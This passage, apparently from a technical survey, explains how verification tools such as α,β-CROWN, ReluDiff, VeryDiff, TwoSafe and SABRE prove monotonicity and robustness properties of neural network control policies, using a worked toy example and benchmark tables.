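If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. This is called a "big-M" encoding, with u and −l in place of the M used to encode the chosen action. For h2 in the toy policy, the last two constraints are h2 ≤ 0.8a and h2 ≤ x − 3a.

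As with the action variables, the solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a then leaves three linear constraints, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These enclose a triangle around the ReLU's bent line on a graph of h against z. For h1, the upper edge is h1 ≤ (2.8/3.8)·x. High ≥ mid requires h1 ≥ 1.5, so x must be at least 2.04. In the perturbed run, h1′ is at least x + s − 1 and at most 1, so x can be at most 2. No x meets both conditions, so the solver can report (high, low) as infeasible without trying any values for the binary variables.

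This worked because l and u were tight. With loose limits of −100 and 100, h1 could be as large as 49.5 at x = 0, where its true value is 0. The relaxed problem would then have solutions, and the solver would have to branch. Large constants also cause numerical errors. Solvers accept binary values that are slightly off, so with u = 100, a value of 0.00001 in place of 0 still allows an output of 0.001.

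Zangooei and colleagues therefore run fast bound propagation before encoding each query, which computes a guaranteed range for each unit, layer by layer. If the whole range is negative, the ReLU becomes the constant 0, and if the whole range is positive, it becomes h = z. The encoding needs no binary variable in either case. Over the full region, the toy pair needs four binary variables.

| Region for x | ReLUs with known phase | Binary variables left |
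|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.8 | none | 4 |
| 0 to 2.2 | h2 and h2′ off | 2 |
| 2.2 to 3.8 | h1 and h1′ on | 2 |
| 1 to 2.8 | all four | 0 |

The query in the last row is an ordinary linear program. Each two-layer CMARS network has 64 ReLUs, so a pair starts with at most 128 binary variables before bound propagation removes any.

The method is complete because there are only finitely many combinations of binary values. A plain feasibility query that times out returns unknown, as in Marabou. Maximising the margin by which the inequalities hold can help, because the solver then keeps a best solution and an upper bound as it runs. If the upper bound is below zero when time runs out, the query is infeasible even though the solver has not found the exact maximum.

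### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, describe branch and bound as repeated use of an incomplete verifier. The verifier computes bounds for a region. If the bounds rule out a violation, the method prunes the region. If it finds a counterexample in the region, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the region and computes new bounds for each part, which are at least as tight as the old ones.

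A paired query needs all its output inequalities to hold at the same input, so bounds that rule out any one of them are enough to prune a region. Here are the simplest bounds for (high, low), which treat each hidden unit as an independent interval:

| Region for x | Largest high − mid | Largest low′ − mid′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.8 | 2.8 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | undecided |
| 0 to 2.2 | 1.2 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.3 | 1 − 0 = 1 | pruned |
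| 2.2 to 3.8 | 2.8 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.3 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | pruned |

On the whole region, the other two inequalities don't help either, because high − low could be as large as 3.1 and low′ − high′ as large as 6.5. One split at x = 2.2 settles both halves, because the base run cannot choose high in the left half and the perturbed run cannot choose low in the right half.

Any split strictly between 2 and 2.5 would have worked. A tool that always halves the widest range would split at 1.9, then at 2.85, then at 2.375, and finish with four pieces instead of two.

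α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds than these. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is h ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives a bound that is linear in the network's inputs, and the maximum of a linear function over a box is always at a corner. For high − mid on the whole toy region, this gives

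high − mid ≤ (2.8/3.8)·x − 4α(x − 3) − 1.5.

With α = 0, the right-hand side is at most 1.3, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it can be as large as 10.5. The tightest bound is 0.71, at α ≈ 0.18, while the true maximum is 0.5. The α in the tool's name refers to tuning these slopes by gradient ascent. The β refers to multipliers that add the constraints from earlier splits to the same calculation. The tool runs these calculations on a graphics processor, which can bound many regions at once.

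In an account that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the tool's developers say it also uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, with tight bounds from the same propagation. The methods therefore overlap, and Gurobi itself runs a branch-and-bound search over the binary variables.

Splitting on ReLUs makes branch and bound complete if the tool exactly solves the linear problems that remain at the end. Splitting on inputs does not guarantee completeness in general. For example, the query (mid, low) with strict inequalities is infeasible, but both runs come arbitrarily close to satisfying it near x = 2 and s = 0. If the tool checks one inequality at a time, it can prune the pieces around that point only by splitting at exactly x = 2. Repeated halving never lands there because x = 2 is 10/19 of the way along the region, so the search would run until its time limit and return unknown.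 The property is still proved on the pieces the tool has pruned. These are boxes of inputs, so a user who can extract them from the tool learns where the property holds.

### Using the fixed actions to tighten the bounds

The triangle relaxation settled (high, low) without a split because it included the inequalities for both runs together. Ordinary bound propagation loses this advantage because it bounds each unit using only the input region. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover it without a linear programming solver.

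Their method, INVPROP, adds each output constraint to the quantity being bounded, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. Take the largest possible value of x in the toy query. A counterexample must satisfy h1′ ≤ 1, and since h1′ ≥ x + s − 1, it must also satisfy 2 − x − s ≥ 0. Adding a non-negative amount can only raise the value, so for any counterexample

x ≤ x + γ(2 − x − s).

With γ = 0, the right-hand side can be as large as 3.8, the edge of the region. With γ = 1, it equals 2 − s, which is at most 2, so every counterexample has x ≤ 2. That caps h1 at 1 and turns h2 off, so high − mid is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A constraint on the perturbed run has therefore ruled out high in the base run, and no splitting is needed to show that the query is infeasible.

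In a deep network, INVPROP's bounds on early layers depend on later ones, so it has to go over the layers repeatedly. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the depth. For an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons, Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP only to the last two hidden layers. Of the 116 instances that were not easy, α,β-CROWN proved 48 without the tighter bounds and six more with them. The gains were similarly modest on four small digit classifiers, with zero to three extra proofs out of 50 inputs for each classifier.

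A query with fixed actions should benefit more than these robustness tests because it has so many output inequalities. The extension of α,β-CROWN that helped Zangooei and colleagues relies on this tightening. They report that the tool could previously combine it only with ReLU splitting, and that they made it work with input splitting too. Each smaller box gives tighter linear bounds, so the output constraints can further narrow the ranges of the hidden units within that box.

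The tightened ranges are valid only for counterexamples to that one query. The bound x ≤ 2 is correct for (high, low), but reusing it for (high, mid) would exclude the real fault near x = 3.1. A tool that shares hidden-unit bounds between queries to save time must share only those computed before it adds any output constraints.

### Splitting inputs or splitting activations

Splitting an input cuts the input region in two, and the tighter bounds on each part can fix the phases of some ReLUs. Splitting an activation fixes one ReLU's phase directly. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods within split-and-conquer, using eight processor cores and a one-hour limit for each problem.

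| Networks | Inputs | Problems | Solved by input splitting | Solved by ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 180 | 175 | 170 |
| Aircraft taxiing from images | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 144 | 181 |
| Digit recognition | 784 | 300 | 97 | 203 |

Input splitting and activation splitting perform about equally well with five inputs, but input splitting falls far behind with hundreds of inputs, because halving one pixel's range hardly changes any hidden unit. On the two image sets, input splitting solved fewer problems than Marabou running on a single core without partitioning, which solved 175 and 151 problems. De Palma and colleagues likewise cite evidence that activation splitting is better for convolutional networks with about a thousand neurons.

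Pairing adds inputs, which seems to make input splitting less suitable. Aurora's acknowledgement property adds three slacks to its nine inputs, and its robustness property adds nine. Halving every input's range once gives 2⁹ = 512 boxes for a single copy, 2¹² = 4,096 for the acknowledgement pair and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 for the robustness pair.

But the slacks have narrow ranges, so the tool usually doesn't need to split them. In the toy pair, halving the range of x lowers the upper limit on the input to h1′ from 3 to 1.1 in the left half, while halving the range of s lowers it only to 2.9. The number of inputs worth splitting is therefore close to the number of inputs the policy has.

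Input splitting has a further advantage for pairs because both copies read x, so one split narrows the ranges in both. A ReLU split fixes one unit in one copy and affects the other copy only through what it implies about x. Pairing usually doubles the number of ReLUs, but a monotonicity property on one feature adds only one input. This is consistent with Zangooei and colleagues' finding that input splitting was more effective than ReLU splitting for their policies in α,β-CROWN.

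Very small boxes lose this advantage. Once a box is narrower than the slack, cutting x further does little to separate the two runs, and the remaining uncertainty is in the difference between them. Some tools split on that difference directly.

### Learned splits and slanted cuts

Solvers mostly choose splits with fixed formulas, such as polarity. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, replaced the formula in Marabou with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy uses the current bounds, the scores from existing rules and the progress of the search to pick a ReLU and the phase to try first. It first learns to imitate the existing rules, then trains on its own choices. The penalty for a split depends on how much of the possible search tree beneath it the solver had to explore.

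In tests on the collision-avoidance networks, the learned policy left 23 queries about the standard safety properties unsolved after an hour each, while the most successful rule left 25 and polarity left 27. The average time was 771 seconds with polarity and 693 with the learned policy. On about 3,000 robustness queries, timeouts fell from 144 to 122 and the average time fell by 6%.

These gains are small, but decomposition produces the setting that Swisa and Katz have in mind, with many related queries about the same network. The 105 monotonicity queries for the larger CMARS share one paired network and differ only in their output inequalities. But training the agent took about two hours, which is 11% of the 17.5 hours these queries would take in sequence if all of them timed out, and the agent might save only 6 to 10%. Training would save time overall only if the same agent were used for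 several properties of the policy.

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, split the input space with slanted cuts. Input splitting normally cuts at right angles to one input's axis, but the boundary where a ReLU switches on usually runs at a slant. Their example is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving the range of one input brings the computed upper bound closer to 1 but never down to 1, so the tool can never prove that the output is at most 1. A single cut along the line where the two inputs are equal settles whether the undecided ReLU is on or off in each of the two pieces, which is enough to complete the proof.

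Their tool, DCut, takes its cuts from the linear bounds on an undecided ReLU. If the lower and upper bounds differ, it may need a third piece for the inputs between them. On the collision-avoidance networks, they compared it with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that splits one input at a time. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 94% of instances, and in one case it needed 64 where ReluVal needed 33,000. But it was faster in only 12% of instances, because each cut requires linear programming. DCut is also not guaranteed to finish.

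In a paired network, every first-layer boundary in the perturbed copy that depends on a free slack is slanted. For example, the unit h2′ switches on along the line x + s = 3, which no cut in x or s alone can follow. With a slack of 0.2, a cut in x alone is at most 0.2 away from that line, so the slant matters little, but it would matter more for properties with wide slacks.

### Clipping away the part already proved

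When bounds fail to verify the property on a whole box, they often verify it on part of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear bounds from the failed attempt to remove that part before the search continues. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

For the toy query, the first pass gives two linear bounds:

high − mid ≤ (2.8/3.8)·x − 1.5
low′ − mid′ ≤ 2 − x − s

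Neither inequality alone rules out a counterexample over the whole region. But a counterexample needs both right-hand sides to be at least zero, which requires x to be at least 2.04 in the first and at most 2 in the second. Clipping the box to these limits leaves it empty, which proves the query infeasible before the first split.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box and then recomputes the hidden units' ranges from linear bounds the tool has already stored. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, this recomputation takes 0.3 seconds per region, while propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds. Complete clipping tightens the range of each selected hidden unit directly, using the same kind of multiplier as INVPROP. With a single constraint, the best multiplier always lies at a corner of a piecewise-linear function (γ = 1 in the toy example), so the tool can find it by sorting the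 corners, without gradient steps. With several constraints, the tool adjusts one multiplier at a time.

Zhou and colleagues measured both on competition benchmarks that suit input splitting. The relaxed version in this table clips after each split, so each half gets its own clipped box.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million regions, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
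| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142 million regions, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million regions, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needs the fewest regions, but on nn4sys it takes almost twice as long as no clipping, because the extra work on each region takes more time than it saves. With either version of clipping, the tool proved one more collision-avoidance property than without it, and the number of proofs was otherwise the same. The largest gains were on much harder problems. With a limit of three days, only complete clipping could prove the stability of a simulated quadrotor over the larger of two regions, and it took 29 hours.

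All these tests used single networks. Clipping should suit queries with fixed actions, because all their output inequalities must hold, so each one gives a valid cut. A query for the larger CMARS gives 58 cuts per region. With that many cuts, relaxed clipping seems the safer version to try first, because it takes only a few operations per input for each cut.

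## Bounding the difference between the two runs

The solvers in the previous section treat the paired network like any other network and rely on splitting to relate the two runs. But the two inputs differ by at most the slack, so most units change very little between runs. A relational bound is a guaranteed range for that change, and it can be far tighter than the range you get by bounding each copy separately and subtracting.

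### Three ranges for one change

The toy policy's high logit is 2·h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5. The quantity to bound is its change between the two runs, high′ − high, for x from 0 to 3.8 and a slack from 0 to 0.2.

Bounding each run separately puts h1 between 0 and 2.8 and h2 between 0 and 0.8 in the unperturbed run, so the high logit lies between −4.7 and 4.1. In the perturbed run, h1′ can reach 3 and h2′ can reach 1, so the high logit lies between −5.5 and 4.5. Subtracting the first range from the second bounds the change in the high logit between −5.5 − 4.1 = −9.6 and 4.5 + 4.7 = 9.2.

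We can instead track the difference between the two runs. The inputs to h1 and h1′ are x − 1 and x + s − 1, which differ by s. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change in its input, so h1′ − h1 is between 0 and 0.2. The same bounds hold for h2′ − h2, and the constant −1.5 cancels. The change in the logit is therefore at least 2·0 − 4·0.2 = −0.8 and at most 2·0.2 − 4·0 = 0.4.

The true range is narrower still, because h2 can only rise where h1 is already on. If h1 rises by p and h2 by q, then q is at most p, so 2p − 4q is at least −2p, which is never below −0.4. The policy's output changes by −0.4 between x = 3.4 and x = 3.6, and by 0.4 between x = 1.5 and x = 1.7.

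| Method | Whole region | After one split at x = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −9.6 to 9.2 | −7.8 to 7.4 |
| Tracked differences | −0.8 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| True range | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

A single split at 1.9 makes the tracked range exact. Below 1.9, h2 is off in both runs. Above it, h1 is on in both runs, so h1 rises by exactly s. The split hardly narrows the separate intervals, because each half is still almost ten times as wide as the slack.

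### Rules for an affine layer and a ReLU

Write z for a ReLU's input and h for its output, with primes for the perturbed run and Δ for the change from the base run. If the second run uses a different network, with weights W′ and biases b′, the change after an affine layer is

Δz = W′·Δh + (W′ − W)·h + (b′ − b).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the difference the new layer introduces. When both runs use the same policy, the last two terms are zero, so Δz = W·Δh.

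For a ReLU, the rule depends on what the tool knows about the unit's phase in each run. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, worked through the nine cases:

| Base run | Perturbed run | Δh |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | z′ |
| on | off | −z |
| on | on | Δz |
| off | unstable | from 0 to the upper limit of z′ |
| unstable | off | from minus the upper limit of z to 0 |
| on | unstable | the larger of Δz and −z |
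| unstable | on | the smaller of Δz and z′ |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and Δz |

The seventh row shows how the derivations work. The base run outputs z and the perturbed run outputs ReLU(z + Δz). If z + Δz is positive, the output changes by Δz. Otherwise, the perturbed output is zero and the change is −z. In both cases, the change is the larger of Δz and −z.

The last row matters most for policies with small slacks. Even when neither phase is known, a small change in a ReLU's input guarantees a small change in its output. All four ReLUs in the toy pair are unstable, and this row alone gave the range of −0.8 to 0.4.

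### From ReluDiff to RABBit

ReluDiff compares a network with a compressed version of itself, such as one with rounded weights, on the same input. In a small example with two inputs, computing each network's output range separately and subtracting the ranges put the output difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Merging the networks and keeping linear expressions in the inputs for as long as possible gave −21.36 to 19.13, and ReluDiff gave −0.53 to 6.81.

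Paulsen and colleagues also tried the easiest comparison, a network with an identical copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs agree. ReluVal, a tool for single networks that splits the input range, timed out after several hours on the merged pair. DeepPoly, which doesn't split the range, could not have proved it in any amount of time.

If the first bound is too loose, ReluDiff also splits an input's range. It chooses inputs with a wide range and a large difference between the two networks' gradients, because an input that strongly affects both networks may barely affect the difference between their outputs. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of aircraft, digit and activity-recognition networks, while no other tool proved more than 413. Later in 2020, the same group refined the approximations in NeuroDiff.

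Comparing two inputs to one network came next. In 2022, Wang, Huang and Zhu published an interleaved twin-network encoding, which adds a variable for the difference between each pair of matching units. If Δz can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the encoding encloses Δh between two straight lines:

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN (2024) combines these lines with information about each unit's phase, much as in the table, and carries the bounds from layer to layer. It doesn't split, so it can't decide the property when a bound is too loose. RABBit, also from 2024 and by some of the same researchers, adds branch and bound, splitting on the ReLUs of individual runs. It was built for universal adversarial perturbations, where the question is whether adding a single change to every input in a fixed set can make the network misclassify all of them. The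 inputs and their correct labels are known, so this problem is closer to a group of linked point properties than to a symbolic property.

### Zonotopes that share their noise

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tracks differences with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms that each range from −1 to 1. For instance, the toy input is x = 1.9 + 1.9a, and the slack is s = 0.1 + 0.1b. Zonotopes handle affine layers exactly, but they approximate an unstable ReLU with a line and add a new noise term for the error.

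Those new terms make the bounds too wide when we subtract one run from the other. In the toy pair, the approximation of h1 is off by up to 0.37 in either direction, and that of h1′ by up to 0.38. The two errors have separate noise terms, so they don't cancel. Subtracting therefore bounds the change in h1 between −0.75 and 0.94, although it is really between 0 and 0.2.

The tool, VeryDiff, therefore keeps a third zonotope for the difference and updates it with rules like those above. For the toy pair, its rule for two unstable ReLUs would bound the change in h1 between -0.2 and 0.2. The three zonotopes share their noise terms, so each difference stays linked to its pair of values.

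VeryDiff compares two networks on the same input, typically an original and a pruned version. To show that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other, it uses the difference zonotope to bound the difference between them. If the bounds are too wide, it splits the input range. On the digit networks from earlier work, VeryDiff completed 1,430% more proofs with the difference zonotope than without it.

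### Why the same trick fails for the chosen class

Tighter bounds on the difference slowed the tool down in experiments on proving that two networks always choose the same class, although they help with other proofs. Teuber and colleagues argue that no other way of bounding the difference would do better on this task.

Suppose we want to prove that an upward slack never changes the toy policy's action from high to mid. High's lead over mid is h1 − 4·h2 − 1.5, and difference tracking shows that it can fall by at most 0.8. But the lead in the base run only has to be at least zero. If it is zero, any fall changes the action, so the 0.8 bound doesn't rule out a change. The bound would help if the lead in the base run had to be above 0.8.

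A confidence threshold supplies that head start. If the softmax probability of the chosen class is at least δ, its logit leads every other logit by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This minimum lead is zero at δ = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The equivalence property of Teuber and colleagues requires the second network to choose the same class wherever the first has confidence of at least δ. The second network's confidence doesn't matter, and this asymmetry makes the difference bound useful.

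In the toy policy, an upward slack can reduce any lead by at most 0.8, which corresponds to a confidence δ of about 0.69. Above that confidence the action cannot change, and proving this requires no splitting. But the policy is that confident only when it chooses mid at inputs above about 3.63, so the proof does not cover the fault at 3.17.

Using the lead in place of the probability is exact for two classes and conservative for more. With six actions and δ = 0.9, the condition also admits some outputs with a confidence as low as 0.64, so the proof has to cover those too. The error vanishes as δ approaches 1. Unlike the softmax approximation from 2024, this method works for any threshold from 0.5 upwards.

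VeryDiff checks the property with one linear program per ordered pair of classes. Each program constrains class k to lead by the required amount in the first network and maximizes the lead of class j over class k in the second. If no pair has a positive maximum, the networks agree. The programs use the difference zonotope as a constraint linking the two networks' outputs.

| Property | Networks | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
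|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs within a tolerance | aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Outputs within a tolerance | digit recognition | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Same class above confidence δ | particle classification | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speed-ups overstate VeryDiff's advantage because all the tools ran on a single processor thread, while α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN's settings also reserved 80% of the time for refining bounds on individual units. VeryDiff's extra proofs are better evidence of its advantage. On the particle networks, α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only ten networks, and VeryDiff's guarantee for each of them held at the same threshold or a lower one. The thresholds matched on three networks, where both tools needed a δ of 0.9999999, which exempts nearly everything. α,β-CROWN was better at finding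 violations, with 110 on the digit networks compared with VeryDiff's 62.

The advantage shrinks as the two networks' weights differ more, because the term (W′ − W)·h grows. For two runs of one policy, that term is always zero, so the looseness in the bound comes from the slack and the ReLUs.

### Two nearby inputs to the same network

Athavale and colleagues adapted these zonotopes to global robustness in their 2026 tool TwoSafe. The two networks are now identical and the inputs differ, so the starting zonotopes have to describe every pair of inputs in the region that are at most ε apart. The obvious ways of doing this go wrong:

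- If both inputs use the same noise terms, they are always equal, and the proof misses every pair that differs.
- If they use unrelated noise terms, the zonotopes allow the inputs to be at opposite ends of the region.
- If the second input is the first plus an extra term of size ε, it can leave the region.

The solution is to give the inputs one large shared term and a small private term each. For a toy input between 0 and 4 and an ε of 0.2, they are

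x = 2 + 1.9a + 0.1b and x′ = 2 + 1.9a + 0.1c.

The difference, 0.1(c − b), is at most 0.2 in size, and both inputs stay between 0 and 4. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this describes exactly the required pairs. They call the result a differential halo zonotope because each shared point has a small halo of inputs around it.

If a tool splits the input range at x = 2 and puts both inputs in the same half, it misses pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 1.95 and 2.05. TwoSafe avoids this by splitting the ranges of the noise terms instead. Halving the range of the noise term a divides the input range into pieces from 0 to 2.1 and from 1.9 to 4, which overlap just enough to keep every pair.

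If only the first input has to lie in the region, as in the general formula, the encoding with an extra term is exact. A one-sided slack then needs only a term with a different centre, such as x′ = x + 0.1 + 0.1b.

In the results below, the original condition applies a confidence threshold only to the base run, and the symmetric condition applies it to both runs. The time limit was two hours.

| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | Threshold | Original condition | Symmetric condition |
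|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |

Network size does not reliably predict verification time. TwoSafe proved every activity-recognition result over the whole input range without any splits. The aircraft network has fewer ReLUs and a hundredth of the inputs, but it has six hidden layers, and each layer's approximations feed into the next. At a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric condition on this network, even though the region covered only part of the input space. The activity network was also trained with a penalty on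 large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

Another weakness of the aircraft results is that the proofs may not apply to any input. To check that a proof isn't empty, TwoSafe runs the network at the centres of its zonotopes and looks for an input with the required confidence. It found one for every network except the aircraft one.

For the activity network at the larger ε, TwoSafe found a real violation of the symmetric condition at a threshold of 0.6 and proved the condition at 0.9, but timed out at 0.7 and 0.8.

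### Splitting on the sign of a difference

TwoSafe splits inputs, and RABBit splits the ReLUs of individual runs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* introduces SABRE, which splits on the difference between the runs. It picks a pair of matching ReLUs, one from each run, and considers separately the cases where the first or the second has the larger input.

If the toy slack s ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the two lines of the twin-network encoding allow h1 to change by up to 0.1 in either direction, even when s = 0 and the runs are identical. The lines are unnecessary if the sign of s is known, because the change is between 0 and s for a positive s and between s and 0 for a negative s. In a small example from the paper, splitting one ReLU in one run put the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, and splitting on the sign of a difference raised the lower limit to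 −0.067.

SABRE puts the constraints on both runs and on their differences into one linear program and minimises or maximises the change in an output. If the bound is too loose and the solution isn't a real violation, SABRE splits the problem. It chooses the split by estimating how much each option would tighten the bound. The estimate takes little computation and comes from the program's dual, in which the bound is a sum of terms for individual units. With randomly chosen splits, SABRE solved 44 aircraft problems beyond those RaVeN solved, instead of 67, and 9 traffic-sign problems instead of 33.

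The property in the tests is that one numerical output changes by at most a set amount when every input changes by at most ε. RaVeN ran first on all 817 problems, and the branch-and-bound methods then tried the ones it could not solve. RABBit could not run on this property, so two methods that split individual ReLUs were built for comparison with SABRE. One chooses splits with the standard rule for single networks, and the other uses SABRE's dual.

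| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by ReLU splitting, standard rule | Added by ReLU splitting, SABRE's dual | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 158 | 10 | 28 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 23 | 33 |

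SABRE added 204 solutions to RaVeN's 115, about twice as many as either alternative added. The other 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved. The image problems are also less global than the property's name suggests, because both inputs had to stay within a small box around one image.

Of these networks, the aircraft ones are the closest to a control policy, and SABRE's advantage over the other methods is largest on them. When SABRE's developers searched for the largest ε each method could certify, the other methods often could not certify any on aircraft and fully connected digit networks where SABRE could.

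### The reversal on CIFAR

On CIFAR, both kinds of ReLU splitting beat SABRE, and the results by ε show where:

| ε | ReLU splitting, standard rule | ReLU splitting, SABRE's dual | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The SABRE paper gives two reasons. When the inputs are very close, the differences inside the network are small too, so splitting them helps little. The CIFAR network also has many more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks, and each split improves only a small part of the bound.

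The first reason fits the table. The second is harder to reconcile with another experiment, which perturbed more and more of the inputs to a digit network. The average number of unstable ReLUs rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068, but SABRE still solved the most problems at every step. At the last step it solved 24 of 45, compared with 15 and 17 for the other two methods. However, perturbing more inputs also makes the differences larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

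ReLU splitting may do well at small ε for a simpler reason. If two inputs are almost equal, a ReLU is usually in the same phase in both runs, so fixing its phase in one run nearly fixes it in the other. The change in its output is then usually either zero or exactly Δz, whereas knowing only the sign of Δz allows any change between zero and Δz.

### What SABRE gives up

For the same reason, SABRE is incomplete. Suppose the property is that the toy policy's high logit falls by at most 0.5 when x rises by up to 0.2. The property holds, because the largest fall is 0.4. Every difference in the hidden layer has the same sign as s, which is never negative, so SABRE has nothing to split. But its linear program still allows x = 2 and s = 0.2 with h1 and h1′ both at 1.3, h2 at 0 and h2′ at 0.2. The logit then appears to fall by 0.8, which is over the limit, so SABRE can neither prove nor refute the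 property, however long it runs.

Splitting on whether h1 is on or off in the base run settles the question. If h1 is off, then x is at most 1, h2 is off in both runs, and the logit cannot fall. If h1 is on, h1 rises by exactly s and the logit falls by at most 2s, or 0.4.

Splitting every unstable ReLU in both runs is complete but can be slow. SABRE's developers argue that completeness matters little in practice, because hard problems have enough differences to split that time runs out first. Their aircraft results support this, but a small policy with a one-sided slack could easily run out of useful signs to split. They suggest mixing the two kinds of split in future, which would need a rule for when to switch.

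### Using relational bounds with fixed actions

A query from the decomposition fixes one action in each run. Most of the methods above instead bound a numerical output.

| Method | What it compares | What it checks | Takes fixed actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff, NeuroDiff | two networks, same input | change in a numerical output | no |
| Twin-network encoding, SABRE | one network, two inputs | change in a numerical output | not as published |
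| RaVeN, RABBit | one network, several inputs | mainly universal perturbations | only known labels |
| VeryDiff | two networks, same input | numerical change or chosen class | yes |
| TwoSafe | one network, two inputs | chosen class, with confidence | yes |

A numerical bound suits Aurora because its network outputs a mean. A reversal requires the mean to fall from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, so a proof that it never falls by as much as 0.5 rules out every reversal. If the mean can fall by 0.5 or more, the verifier still has to check the two separate conditions.

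For Pensieve or CMARS, a bound on the change in one logit doesn't determine the action. SABRE's linear program contains the outputs of both runs, so one could add the inequalities for a fixed pair of actions to it. The rule for choosing splits would need to change somewhat, because it estimates a split's effect on a single output difference.

TwoSafe is closer to what these policies need. Its linear program requires one class to have the highest score in the base run and another in the perturbed run. With both thresholds at 0.5, the required leads are zero and the program contains exactly the inequalities of a fixed-action query. A user with a list of invalid pairs could check only those pairs, after changing the input encoding to handle a one-sided slack.

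Teuber and colleagues objected that difference bounds don't help when neither run needs a head start. The toy queries suggest that this objection applies less to ordered actions than to classes. In (mid, low), mid's lead over low is h1 − 1, which never falls when x rises. Difference tracking therefore proves the query infeasible without any splits, provided the inequalities are strict. In the previous section, repeatedly halving the input ran forever on this same query.

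In the (high, low) query, high has a head start over low because it must also beat mid. That requires h1 to be at least 1.5, which puts high at least 0.5 above low. After one split at x = 1.9, the tracked bound shows that the high logit falls by at most 0.4. The low logit is constant, so low cannot overtake high. Only the (high, mid) query has neither advantage, and it has a real violation.

A tolerance of several levels removes the neighbouring pairs from the list and keeps pairs like (high, low), so relational bounds should suit such properties better than they suit plain agreement between classifiers. However, keeping the sign of a difference is harder in a deep network. Once a layer combines rising units with positive and negative weights, the tool can no longer determine which way the next layer's units move without splitting.

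## Solver time and undecided queries on real policies

Zangooei and colleagues paired each policy with itself, fixed the two actions, and gave the queries to general-purpose engines without using relational bounds. Each query had a limit of 600 seconds. Their results show how often queries about real policies go undecided and what makes that less likely.

### Networks, properties and engines

The study covers seven networks. Pensieve picks video bitrates, CMARS allots radio capacity and Aurora sets a sending rate.

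| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Parameters | Queries per monotonicity property | Queries for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 25 | 448 | 27,142 | 6 | 12 |
| Pensieve, large | 25 | 896 | 103,174 | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, two layers, 15 levels | 19 | 64 | 2,191 | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, two layers, 30 levels | 19 | 64 | 2,686 | 105 | 210 |
| CMARS, three layers, 15 levels | 19 | 96 | 3,247 | 28 | 56 |
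| CMARS, three layers, 30 levels | 19 | 96 | 3,742 | 105 | 210 |
| Aurora | 9 | 256 | about 34,000 | 1 | 2 |

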